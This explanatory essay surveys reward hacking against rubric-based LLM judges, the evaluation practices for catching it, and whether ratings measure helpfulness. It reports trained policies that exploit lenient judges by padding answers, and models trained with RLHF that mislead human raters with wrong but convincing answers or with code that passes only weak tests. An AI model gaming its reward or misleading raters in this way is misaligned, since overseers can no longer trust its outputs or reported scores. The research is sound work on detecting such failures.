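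Results on HealthBench, which uses a different grader and different rubrics written by physicians, agreed with the panel's. The policy trained with the weaker judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36% of cases the judge accepted part of a requirement, such as two examples where the criterion demanded three. In 35% it gave credit for something the response only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The researchers think the similar proportions point to a general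 weakness in rubric grading. Both training judges come from OpenAI, though, so the weakness may be specific to that company's models.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The panel is also an imperfect standard. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as passed or failed. They measured agreement using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for passes and for failures, where 100 is perfect.

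| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| The three panel judges, when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The strong training judge matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so when the panel rejects a fifth of the new credit from that judge, it isn't clear which is right. The weak judge's results are easier to interpret because it also matched the experts less well. But the experts marked responses from older GPT-4 models, and no experts marked the trained policies' responses.

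The table also contains evidence that judges from different companies make the same mistakes. The unanimous verdict of three judges matched the experts about as well as a single judge's verdict did. If each judge had caught 80% of a response's failures and missed failures independently of the others, all three would have rejected only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the failures, and their unanimous verdict would have matched the experts noticeably worse than one judge's. The three must therefore have given the same verdict on most criteria, including many where the experts disagreed with them.

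Some of those disagreements are probably the experts' mistakes, since human graders on similar tasks agree with each other only about this well. The rest are errors that models from three companies share. A panel of judges therefore has the same weakness as an ensemble of reward models, because a policy can exploit any error that all the members make.

Judges from different model families are still useful, because GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as both training judges and may share some of their leniency. Since the exploitation rate requires a unanimous rejection, such leniency would make the measured rate too low. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, though this holds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct.

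### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Asking three frontier models about every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, have it write responses, and then calculate how probable the policy would find those same responses without the rubric:

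gap = (average log-probability per token without the rubric) − (average log-probability per token with the rubric)

A token is a word or part of a word. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. A gap near zero means the policy writes much the same way with or without the rubric.

In all four runs the gap closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two reached their best values within 100 steps of each other. The training score of the policies trained with a weak judge kept rising until the end or very nearly, so it could not be used to decide when to stop. A developer could use the gap to choose a stopping point without consulting an outside judge. But the gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it cannot detect flaws in the rubric itself.

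While checking this method, the researchers found that the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical rubrics when it could read them. Without the rubric, no medical policy trained with a weak judge scored above 0.38 at any checkpoint they tabulated. A high rubric score therefore depends heavily on knowing which points the rubric's writer wanted. Similarly, the search system Crucible did far better once it had the assessors' questions.

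### Changing the question

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the same panel of three models compare responses without the rubric. Each pair answered the same medical question, with one response from the untrained model and one from the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Both methods produced a clear majority winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

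The judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. When a language model classified 12,956 rubric items, criteria of this kind carried about 90% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried only about 9%. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

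A rubric might give one point for each of nine facts and one point for making no false statements. A response with four of the facts and no false statements scores 5 out of 10, while one with seven of the facts and three false statements scores 7. Even a judge who applied this rubric perfectly would reward the policy more for writing the second kind of response.

The trained medical policy changed in this direction. The share of criteria for including something that it met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score on criteria for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

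HealthBench's rubrics are less one-sided, with 76% of the weight on what to include and 22% on what to avoid, and the reversal was weaker there. Judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model, but on only 57% of the questions with a clear winner under both methods, and the average overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This fits the explanation, though two sets of rubrics are not enough to confirm it. The researchers did not retrain a policy on rebalanced rubrics, which would have tested it more directly.

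### The new question has its own tastes

The judges without a rubric still had instructions. Their prompt required a score for conciseness and told them to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. It also based the factual score on the number of false claims, with five or more receiving the lowest mark. A response with 40 claims and four errors would get a worse factual score than one with 10 claims and one error, although 90% of the claims in each are correct.

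The trained policy's claims may not have become less reliable. As training progressed, responses that met more of the inclusion criteria contained more claims and more false ones, but the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with meeting those criteria (−0.01). More false statements can harm a patient, even in a longer answer, but some of the preference for the untrained model may reflect the prompt's bias against long answers.

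*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lets us see how much the wording matters. The researchers repeated the medical experiment with a different training judge and found an even stronger reversal. Without the rubric, and with the same prompt as Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, GPT-5.4 chose the trained policy over the untrained model in only 3.1% of comparisons.

They then tried to fix the problem with a reward they call FORK. It combines recall, the weighted share of rubric criteria that a response meets, with precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. In the simplest version the reward is

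2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A response with 40% recall and 20% precision scores 27%, while one with 30% of each scores 30%. The scoring therefore penalizes the policy for padding, even when the padding meets a few more criteria.

The researchers compared FORK with several other rewards, first with Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt and then, for most of the policies, with a prompt from an earlier study. The percentages below are win rates against the untrained model, whose responses averaged 2,432 characters.

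| What the training rewarded | Average length | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric coverage only | 9,195 | 3.1% | not reported |
| Coverage and precision, with precision criteria written before training | 6,748 | 20.7% | 88.6% |
| Coverage and precision, with criteria updated during training | 6,699 | 14.3% | 65.2% |
| Coverage and precision, with the judge deciding directly what is necessary | 4,312 | 44.0% | 84.6% |
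| The judge's overall preference | 3,584 | 65.4% | 80.8% |
| FORK | 3,533 | 68.0% | 84.8% |

The second row shows most clearly that changing the prompt can reverse the result for the same policy. That policy lost about four in five comparisons under the first prompt and won almost nine in ten under the second. Policies with shorter responses generally did better under the first prompt, but under the second, the policy that wrote the longest tested responses had the highest win rate in the table.

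Ryu and colleagues excluded the policy trained only on coverage from the second test because its win rates were already so low. A loss under the second prompt as well would have greatly strengthened the case that rubric training made the responses worse, while a win would have meant that much of the reversal came from one prompt's wording.

FORK won under both prompts, which is better evidence than winning under either alone. But the first prompt is not fully held out for FORK, because judges using it score conciseness, relevance and factual correctness, and FORK's reward covers nearly the same qualities. The same prompt can still be an independent test for a policy trained on a different reward.

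### A growing gap between two judges

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) changed the requests, the rubrics and the judge between training and testing. They trained Qwen3 models on rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a held-out judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the policy on a benchmark whose rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics. The held-out judge costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it could not supply the training scores as well.

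For the 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions, the training judge's and held-out judge's scores both rose at first. The held-out judge's score peaked at 31.2% at about step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. In science, the held-out judge's score had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

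Yang and colleagues argue that the size of such a gap means little by itself, because one judge may simply be more generous. If the training judge always gives 20 points more, scores of 50 and 30 might become 65 and 45 as the policy improves, and the gap stays at 20. A constant difference can't make one score fall while the other rises, so they treat that divergence as the sign of reward hacking.

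The gap between two judges' scores can also grow without any hacking if the judges differ by a proportion instead of a fixed amount. Suppose the held-out judge accepts 60% of what the training judge accepts. If a real improvement raises the training judge's score from 50 to 70, the held-out judge's score rises from 30 to 42, and the gap widens from 20 to 28. A reference score that falls while the training score rises, as happened in these runs, is a clearer warning.

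The held-out judge's scores could still mislead if its errors change as the policy changes. For example, a judge that penalizes headings would give lower scores as headings became more common. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot rule this out, so they also looked at the responses. Late in training, the policy's responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late response in science reached the length limit. The held-out judge's lower scores therefore seem justified.

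A steady gap between the training score and the reference score doesn't rule out exploitation, either. In the earlier experiments with reasoning judges, the two scores rose together while the policies exploited both judges.

### Making the rubric harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout* describes a method that removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step. All responses to the same request are still graded on the same criteria, so they can be compared fairly. A stock opening that satisfies "well organized" earns a reward only at the steps where that criterion is present. This is meant to make the policy rely less on tricks aimed at a single criterion.

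Dropping about half of the criteria raised the held-out judge's average score for the largest policy over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The method is less effective when a rubric accidentally repeats a requirement, because if two criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which raised the scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the subject and the size of the policy.

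Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the policy trained with dropout peaked at 69.8% and finished near 53%. Most conditions had only one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than dropout. The ordinary science policy's best score was 67.5%, near step 200, well above the late average with dropout. But to find that step, a developer has to keep checking the held-out judge's scores, and is then using the judge to help choose the model.

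### How a held-out grader wears out

A grader that helps choose among models is no longer fully held out, even if it never supplies a reward. The first problem is that the top score is partly luck, as it is when many variants are tested on Arena. If 30 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average.

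The peak scores in *Rubric Dropout* are probably a little too high, because each is the best of about 30 evaluations. Yang and colleagues based their main comparisons on averages over a fixed range of steps, which avoids most of this exaggeration.

Testing a setting on new requests removes the luck involved in choosing it. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained policies with pairs of judges and ignored responses on which the two judges disagreed by more than a chosen limit. For science, they chose the limit on half of GPQA Diamond's questions and reported results on the other half. For medicine, they compared five settings on 1,000 HealthBench requests, then reported results on 3,931 requests that included those 1,000.

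Reuse probably had a tiny effect on the medical result. Scores on the 1,000 requests had a standard error of about 1 point, so chance might have raised the best score among five equally good settings by 1.2 points on those requests, or 0.3 points over the full set. The method led the best single judge by 2.5 points. On the clean half of the science questions, it led by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The smaller lead doesn't show that reuse created the medical result, because the two tests differ in many ways besides how the researchers chose the limit.

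New requests do not help with the second problem, the judge's taste. If a held-out judge scores long answers higher and a developer uses it to choose among many checkpoints, reward settings and starting models, the chosen model will tend to write long answers. Each choice passes on only a little of the judge's taste, but a team may make hundreds of choices during a project, which amounts to training on the judge slowly and by hand.

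The simplest protection is to use one grader during development and keep another, with its own requests, for a single final test. If the result is disappointing and the developer goes back to improve the model, the final grader has become a development grader, and the next test needs a new one. Recruiting new human raters for each test soon becomes expensive. A new model judge may make the same mistakes as the old one, so the supply of useful replacements is also limited.

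### What developers should disclose

Readers can judge how independent a test was only if the developer names every rater that supplied a training signal, helped choose a model or graded the result. The developer should also state what those raters have in common, including their company, model family, instructions and rubric. Liu, Harrington and colleagues do much of this. They point out that GPT-4o-mini supplied training scores and also graded the medical test, and they regraded the responses with a judge from another model family. The rankings were similar, and their method came first with both judges.

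The judges' full instructions matter as much as their names. Mahmoud and colleagues printed the instructions, so readers can see that they told the judges without a rubric to mark down long lists with errors. A developer who tried several prompts should report the results of all of them for every model, because the choice of prompt can change a win rate from 21% to 89%.

Developers should also state how many checkpoints and settings they compared, which requests they used to choose among them, and whether those requests appear in the final test. They should report scores from both the training judge and the held-out judge throughout training, since a final score alone can't show that the model was better 300 steps earlier. Average response length before and after training is easy to report and would have given an early hint of trouble in several of these experiments.

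A developer who relies on a model judge should report how well it agrees with people, and which model's responses were used to measure this. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* describes checking rubric scores against held-out expert judgments before training began. This can catch a bad rubric early, but people also need to grade a sample of the finished model's responses. If nobody has, the developer should say so next to the win rate.

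## Whether helpfulness is anything more than a good rating

Held-out grading is useful only if a response can earn a good rating without being helpful. There is a serious argument that it can't. Helping people means serving them by their own standards, not by someone else's idea of what is good for them, and a person's rating measures how well a response did that. On this view, a developer who trains and tests a model on ratings is aiming at helpfulness and measuring it. Using ratings for both is no more suspicious than a restaurant changing its menu to suit its customers and then asking the same customers whether the food has improved.

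If helpfulness is nothing more than a good rating, most talk of bias is a mistake. Splitting a rating into helpfulness, bias and noise assumes that some of what raters like is not helpfulness. But people who rate long answers highly may simply want long answers. General readers enjoyed AI-written passages that experts in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues marked down, and it would be presumptuous to tell those readers that they hadn't enjoyed them. A developer who overrules ratings may only be replacing users' tastes with the developer's own.

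### Four requests

The argument works best for something like a poem. Suppose someone asks for a birthday poem for a friend, reads it and loves it. No hidden fact about the poem could show they were wrong to love it. Their rating has some of the authority of a patient's report of pain, which a doctor can doubt only by doubting the patient's sincerity.

The authority to say whether a response was helpful belongs to the person who made the request. InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what customers wanted, and a model judge has to infer it too. Their ratings may be good predictions of what a user would say, but they aren't the user's own view. Removing the rubric can also reverse a model judge's verdict, so there is no single rating to equate with helpfulness. The argument that helpfulness is just a good rating therefore covers only users' ratings of their own conversations, and most training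 and test ratings come from other sources.

Next, suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give a small child, and the response confidently states twice the safe dose. The parent finds it quick and clear and gives it a thumbs-up. The first premise still holds, because the parent wants a safe child. The second premise fails, because the parent could judge only what they could see. Unlike a report of pain, the rating depends for its accuracy on a fact outside the person who gives it.

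The phrase "by their own lights" is ambiguous when a model flatters someone. Someone shows a model a poor business plan, and the model praises it. The person enjoys the praise and rates it highly, as users did in OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update. They also want the business to succeed, and probably care about that far more than about a pleasant minute. Both wishes are their own, so judging the praise by their own lights doesn't settle which wish counts. If they had asked for encouragement the night before a pitch, the praise might have been the help they needed.

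Users can judge code that looks right less easily than a poem but more easily than a drug dose. They can run the code and find some mistakes at once, but others appear months later, when it receives an unusual input.

These cases involve three kinds of evidence. The first is approval on sight, which the user gives after reading the response but before acting on it, and this is what a rating normally records. The second is approval that the user gives or withholds after learning the consequences. The third is an outcome measure, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the response.

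| Request | Approval on sight | Approval after learning the consequences | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday poem | The user likes it | The friend liked it too | None |
| Drug dose | The answer sounds clear and sure | The child recovered, or didn't | Match with the official dose |
| Business plan | The comments are pleasant | The business did well or badly, partly by luck | Profit after some years |
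| Code | It looks sensible | It worked in use | It passes tests |

A defender of ratings can fall back on defining a helpful response as one the user would approve of after learning how things turned out. This is a much better account of helpfulness, and it still lets the user decide what counts as helpful. But it concedes that helpfulness is more than a good rating given on sight. The user's immediate approval becomes evidence of what they would say later, and that evidence can mislead, especially after a developer has trained a model to produce it.

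Even approval given later is an incomplete test of helpfulness. The parent may never connect the child's illness with the dose, and users rarely find out what would have happened with a different response, or with none.

### Answers that look right

Experiments can measure how often raters approve wrong answers or reject correct ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied two tasks with known answers. In the first, a small Llama 2 model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Raters hired through Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, a small coding model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each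 program was correct, and could test it with inputs of their own.

Wen and colleagues paid raters more for correct verdicts, which gave them a reason to care whether an answer was right. A rater who approved an answer therefore believed it was correct.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and another against a task-specific one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, raters had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

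| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but the raters' error rate rose. On the reading questions, it ended near or above the 50% that a coin toss would give. The higher approval could have been harmless if raters had merely become more willing to accept right answers, but that would have lowered their error rate.

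The raters put as much effort into checking the trained policy's answers as the original model's. They used the full three minutes on reading questions for both, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540). In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its mistake was easy to find because the code was clearly organized.

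*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, later found that the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, when the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained. The reward models received none of the passage. If a policy can't find the right answer and the reward model can't check it, the policy can raise its score only by sounding more convincing. In a rerun of the original experiment, policies learned to choose the same option, either the first or the second, nearly every time.

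According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic because human raters can't check everything. But the original paper doesn't mention it and presents the training as standard practice.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, giving the policy and the reward model the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the training score. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance, so the full passages account for much of the improvement. They did not repeat the human ratings. They found that about a third of the problem statements in the programming task had also lost their endings, but they did not retrain a policy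 for that task.

The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary training misleads people. They are still good evidence that approval can diverge from correctness, because the human raters did have the passages and still approved more wrong answers. The rerun also supports part of the case for ratings, which is that being right may be the easiest way to score well when a policy can work out the right answer and the reward model can check it.

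### Answers that convince a model judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when the rater can check the answer but doesn't. In this self-play experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then judged whether each answer was correct without seeing the official one. Zhou used DPO to train the model on these verdicts. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 new problems had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy had stayed at about 0.20.

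A pass rate has two sources:

pass rate = accuracy × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

In one of the three training runs, the judge accepted about 96% of right answers throughout, while the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. With one answer in five correct, the pass rate rises from 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.71 to 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.92, and nearly all of that increase comes from accepting more wrong answers.

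A pass rate can't exceed 1, so it can't overstate accuracy by more than the share of wrong answers. That limit was 80 points here, because Zhou had deliberately lowered accuracy by making the model answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode off. On a related set of problems where the model could reason at length, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after self-play was only 9 points. A pass rate can therefore mislead most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which for current frontier models are far harder than school mathematics.

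Other judges accepted the same errors. Zhou used a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three models did. In one run, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 44% to 55%, and across three runs the final share averaged 65%. As a control, Zhou rewarded answers in training for matching the official answer instead of for the judge's verdict. Accuracy then rose by about 3 points and the amount by which the judge overstated it hardly changed, so the inflation came from training on the judge's approval.

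The judge here is a model, not the user, so this case doesn't test whether an answer is helpful by the user's own standards. But the judge was asked whether an answer was correct, and it failed at that even though it could solve 93% of the problems itself. Telling it to recompute the answer first didn't help much, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems. When Zhou required it to write down its own answer before comparing, with the candidate answer still in view, the figure fell to 1.2%.

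The same rater with the same information gave opposite verdicts depending on how much work it did first, which is a problem for anyone who wants to equate helpfulness with a rating. Having the judge commit to its own solution before rating is a practical remedy, but only when the question has a definite answer and the judge can find it. On programming problems, the weakest judge did slightly worse with this method because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

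### Programmers who misjudged their tools

People can also misjudge help after they have used it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the programmers recorded how long each task took.

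Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

These programmers had more evidence than someone who rates a response on sight, because they had used the suggestions, fixed them and sent the finished work to reviewers. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they couldn't compare the two directly. Random assignment made a comparison possible across the whole set of tasks. The programmers were asked about time, and they thought AI had sped up their work when it had slowed it down. They were wrong about that even if, as a defender of ratings could reply, speed isn't everything and work with AI may be more pleasant.

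The slowdown itself is probably out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported a second trial, begun in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason.

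In a May report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) says it knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that compared people's impressions with measured results for the same people and the same quantity. The trial had only sixteen participants, and none of them were using a model trained on their own ratings. It is evidence that sincere impressions of help can be wrong, but not that training on ratings makes those impressions less accurate.

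*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared several models by both ratings and results. In the study, 243 programmers, most of them students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Each person worked either without a model or with one, which served as a chat assistant or as an autocomplete tool that suggests the next lines of code. Those without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task.

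| Model | Time per task, compared with no model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |

Users of the larger CodeLlama model finished tasks faster than users of the smaller one, but they rated the larger model lower and accepted fewer of its suggestions. Programmers also rated chat assistants significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed similarly with either.

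The evidence for a mismatch is suggestive at best. Each condition had only about 25 to 40 people, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance (p = 0.19). GPT-3.5 did best of the three on every measure in the table, so the mismatch depends on one model. Each participant used only one model, so the ratings are not direct comparisons.

Users had good reasons for some of the low ratings. The chat version of the larger CodeLlama took about 10 seconds to respond, twice as long as the others, and users of its autocomplete version often complained that suggestions ignored the surrounding code. Slow responses and irrelevant suggestions make a model worse to use, even if the time per task doesn't reflect them.

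Mozannar and colleagues also recorded whether accepted suggestions were still in the program 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, since programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted, then delete it. By this measure, the larger CodeLlama and GPT-3.5 both beat the smaller CodeLlama, as they did on task times. After a minute of use, the programmers' choices matched their results more closely. Developers could easily collect this kind of delayed approval for many products, for example by checking whether a user kept a paragraph or rewrote it.

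### What outcome measures miss

For many requests, such as a birthday poem, developers have no outcomes to count, so ratings are the best evidence of helpfulness, even if they can mislead. Developers could improve the ratings by collecting them from the person who made the request and by waiting a while before asking.

Other outcomes arrive too late and depend too much on luck for a developer to use them to choose between two checkpoints. Suppose good advice raises a new company's chance of surviving five years from 50% to 55%, which would be a valuable effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 1,600 companies with the advice and another 1,600 without it, and would have to wait five years. Checking the advice against expert opinion is much faster, but an expert's opinion is also a rating.

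Outcome measures are also narrow. Earlier studies of AI and programming counted lines of code, code submissions or requests to merge changes into a project, and found increases of 14% to 51%. Becker and colleagues point out that these counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose or people may split their work into smaller pieces. Their trial avoided this problem by defining the tasks before random assignment.

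Time on a fixed task can also be a misleading measure. Some participants in the second trial said that the quality of their code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed depending on whether they could use AI. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times.

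METR had expected such a gap, because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an afternoon. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, so the time saved looks enormous, but the display may hardly matter to the project. Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR read seven responses that claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its questions about value. Two of these respondents had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

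Benchmarks with automatic tests are even narrower because they measure the model working alone. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, the chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher on a standard coding benchmark than the chat version of the larger CodeLlama. But people using GPT-3.5 were only 8.3% faster than those using CodeLlama, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, an outcome measure can become circular if developers train on it. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward was a test result instead of an opinion. The policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests, and its incorrect programs then also passed the simple tests that raters wrote themselves. A developer who reported the pass rate on two easy tests per problem would have claimed a large improvement. The training signal and the evaluation both left out hard inputs, which is the same error as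 when both depend on a shared human taste.

Better test coverage reduces the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only programs that passed every test, an average of about 34 per problem, correctness improved and raters judged the programs with more confidence and better calibration. Correctness still meant passing those tests, so the result doesn't show whether the programs had faults the tests can't detect. Checking the final number in school mathematics leaves less room for error, but a policy can still reach the right number by bad reasoning.

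Wen and colleagues also trained a policy on the reading task with a reward only for choosing the right option. Accuracy rose, but nothing in the reward favored good explanations. Raters often found the policy's arguments unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs a good explanation as well as a correct choice. The raters noticed the poor explanations, which the outcome measure could not detect.
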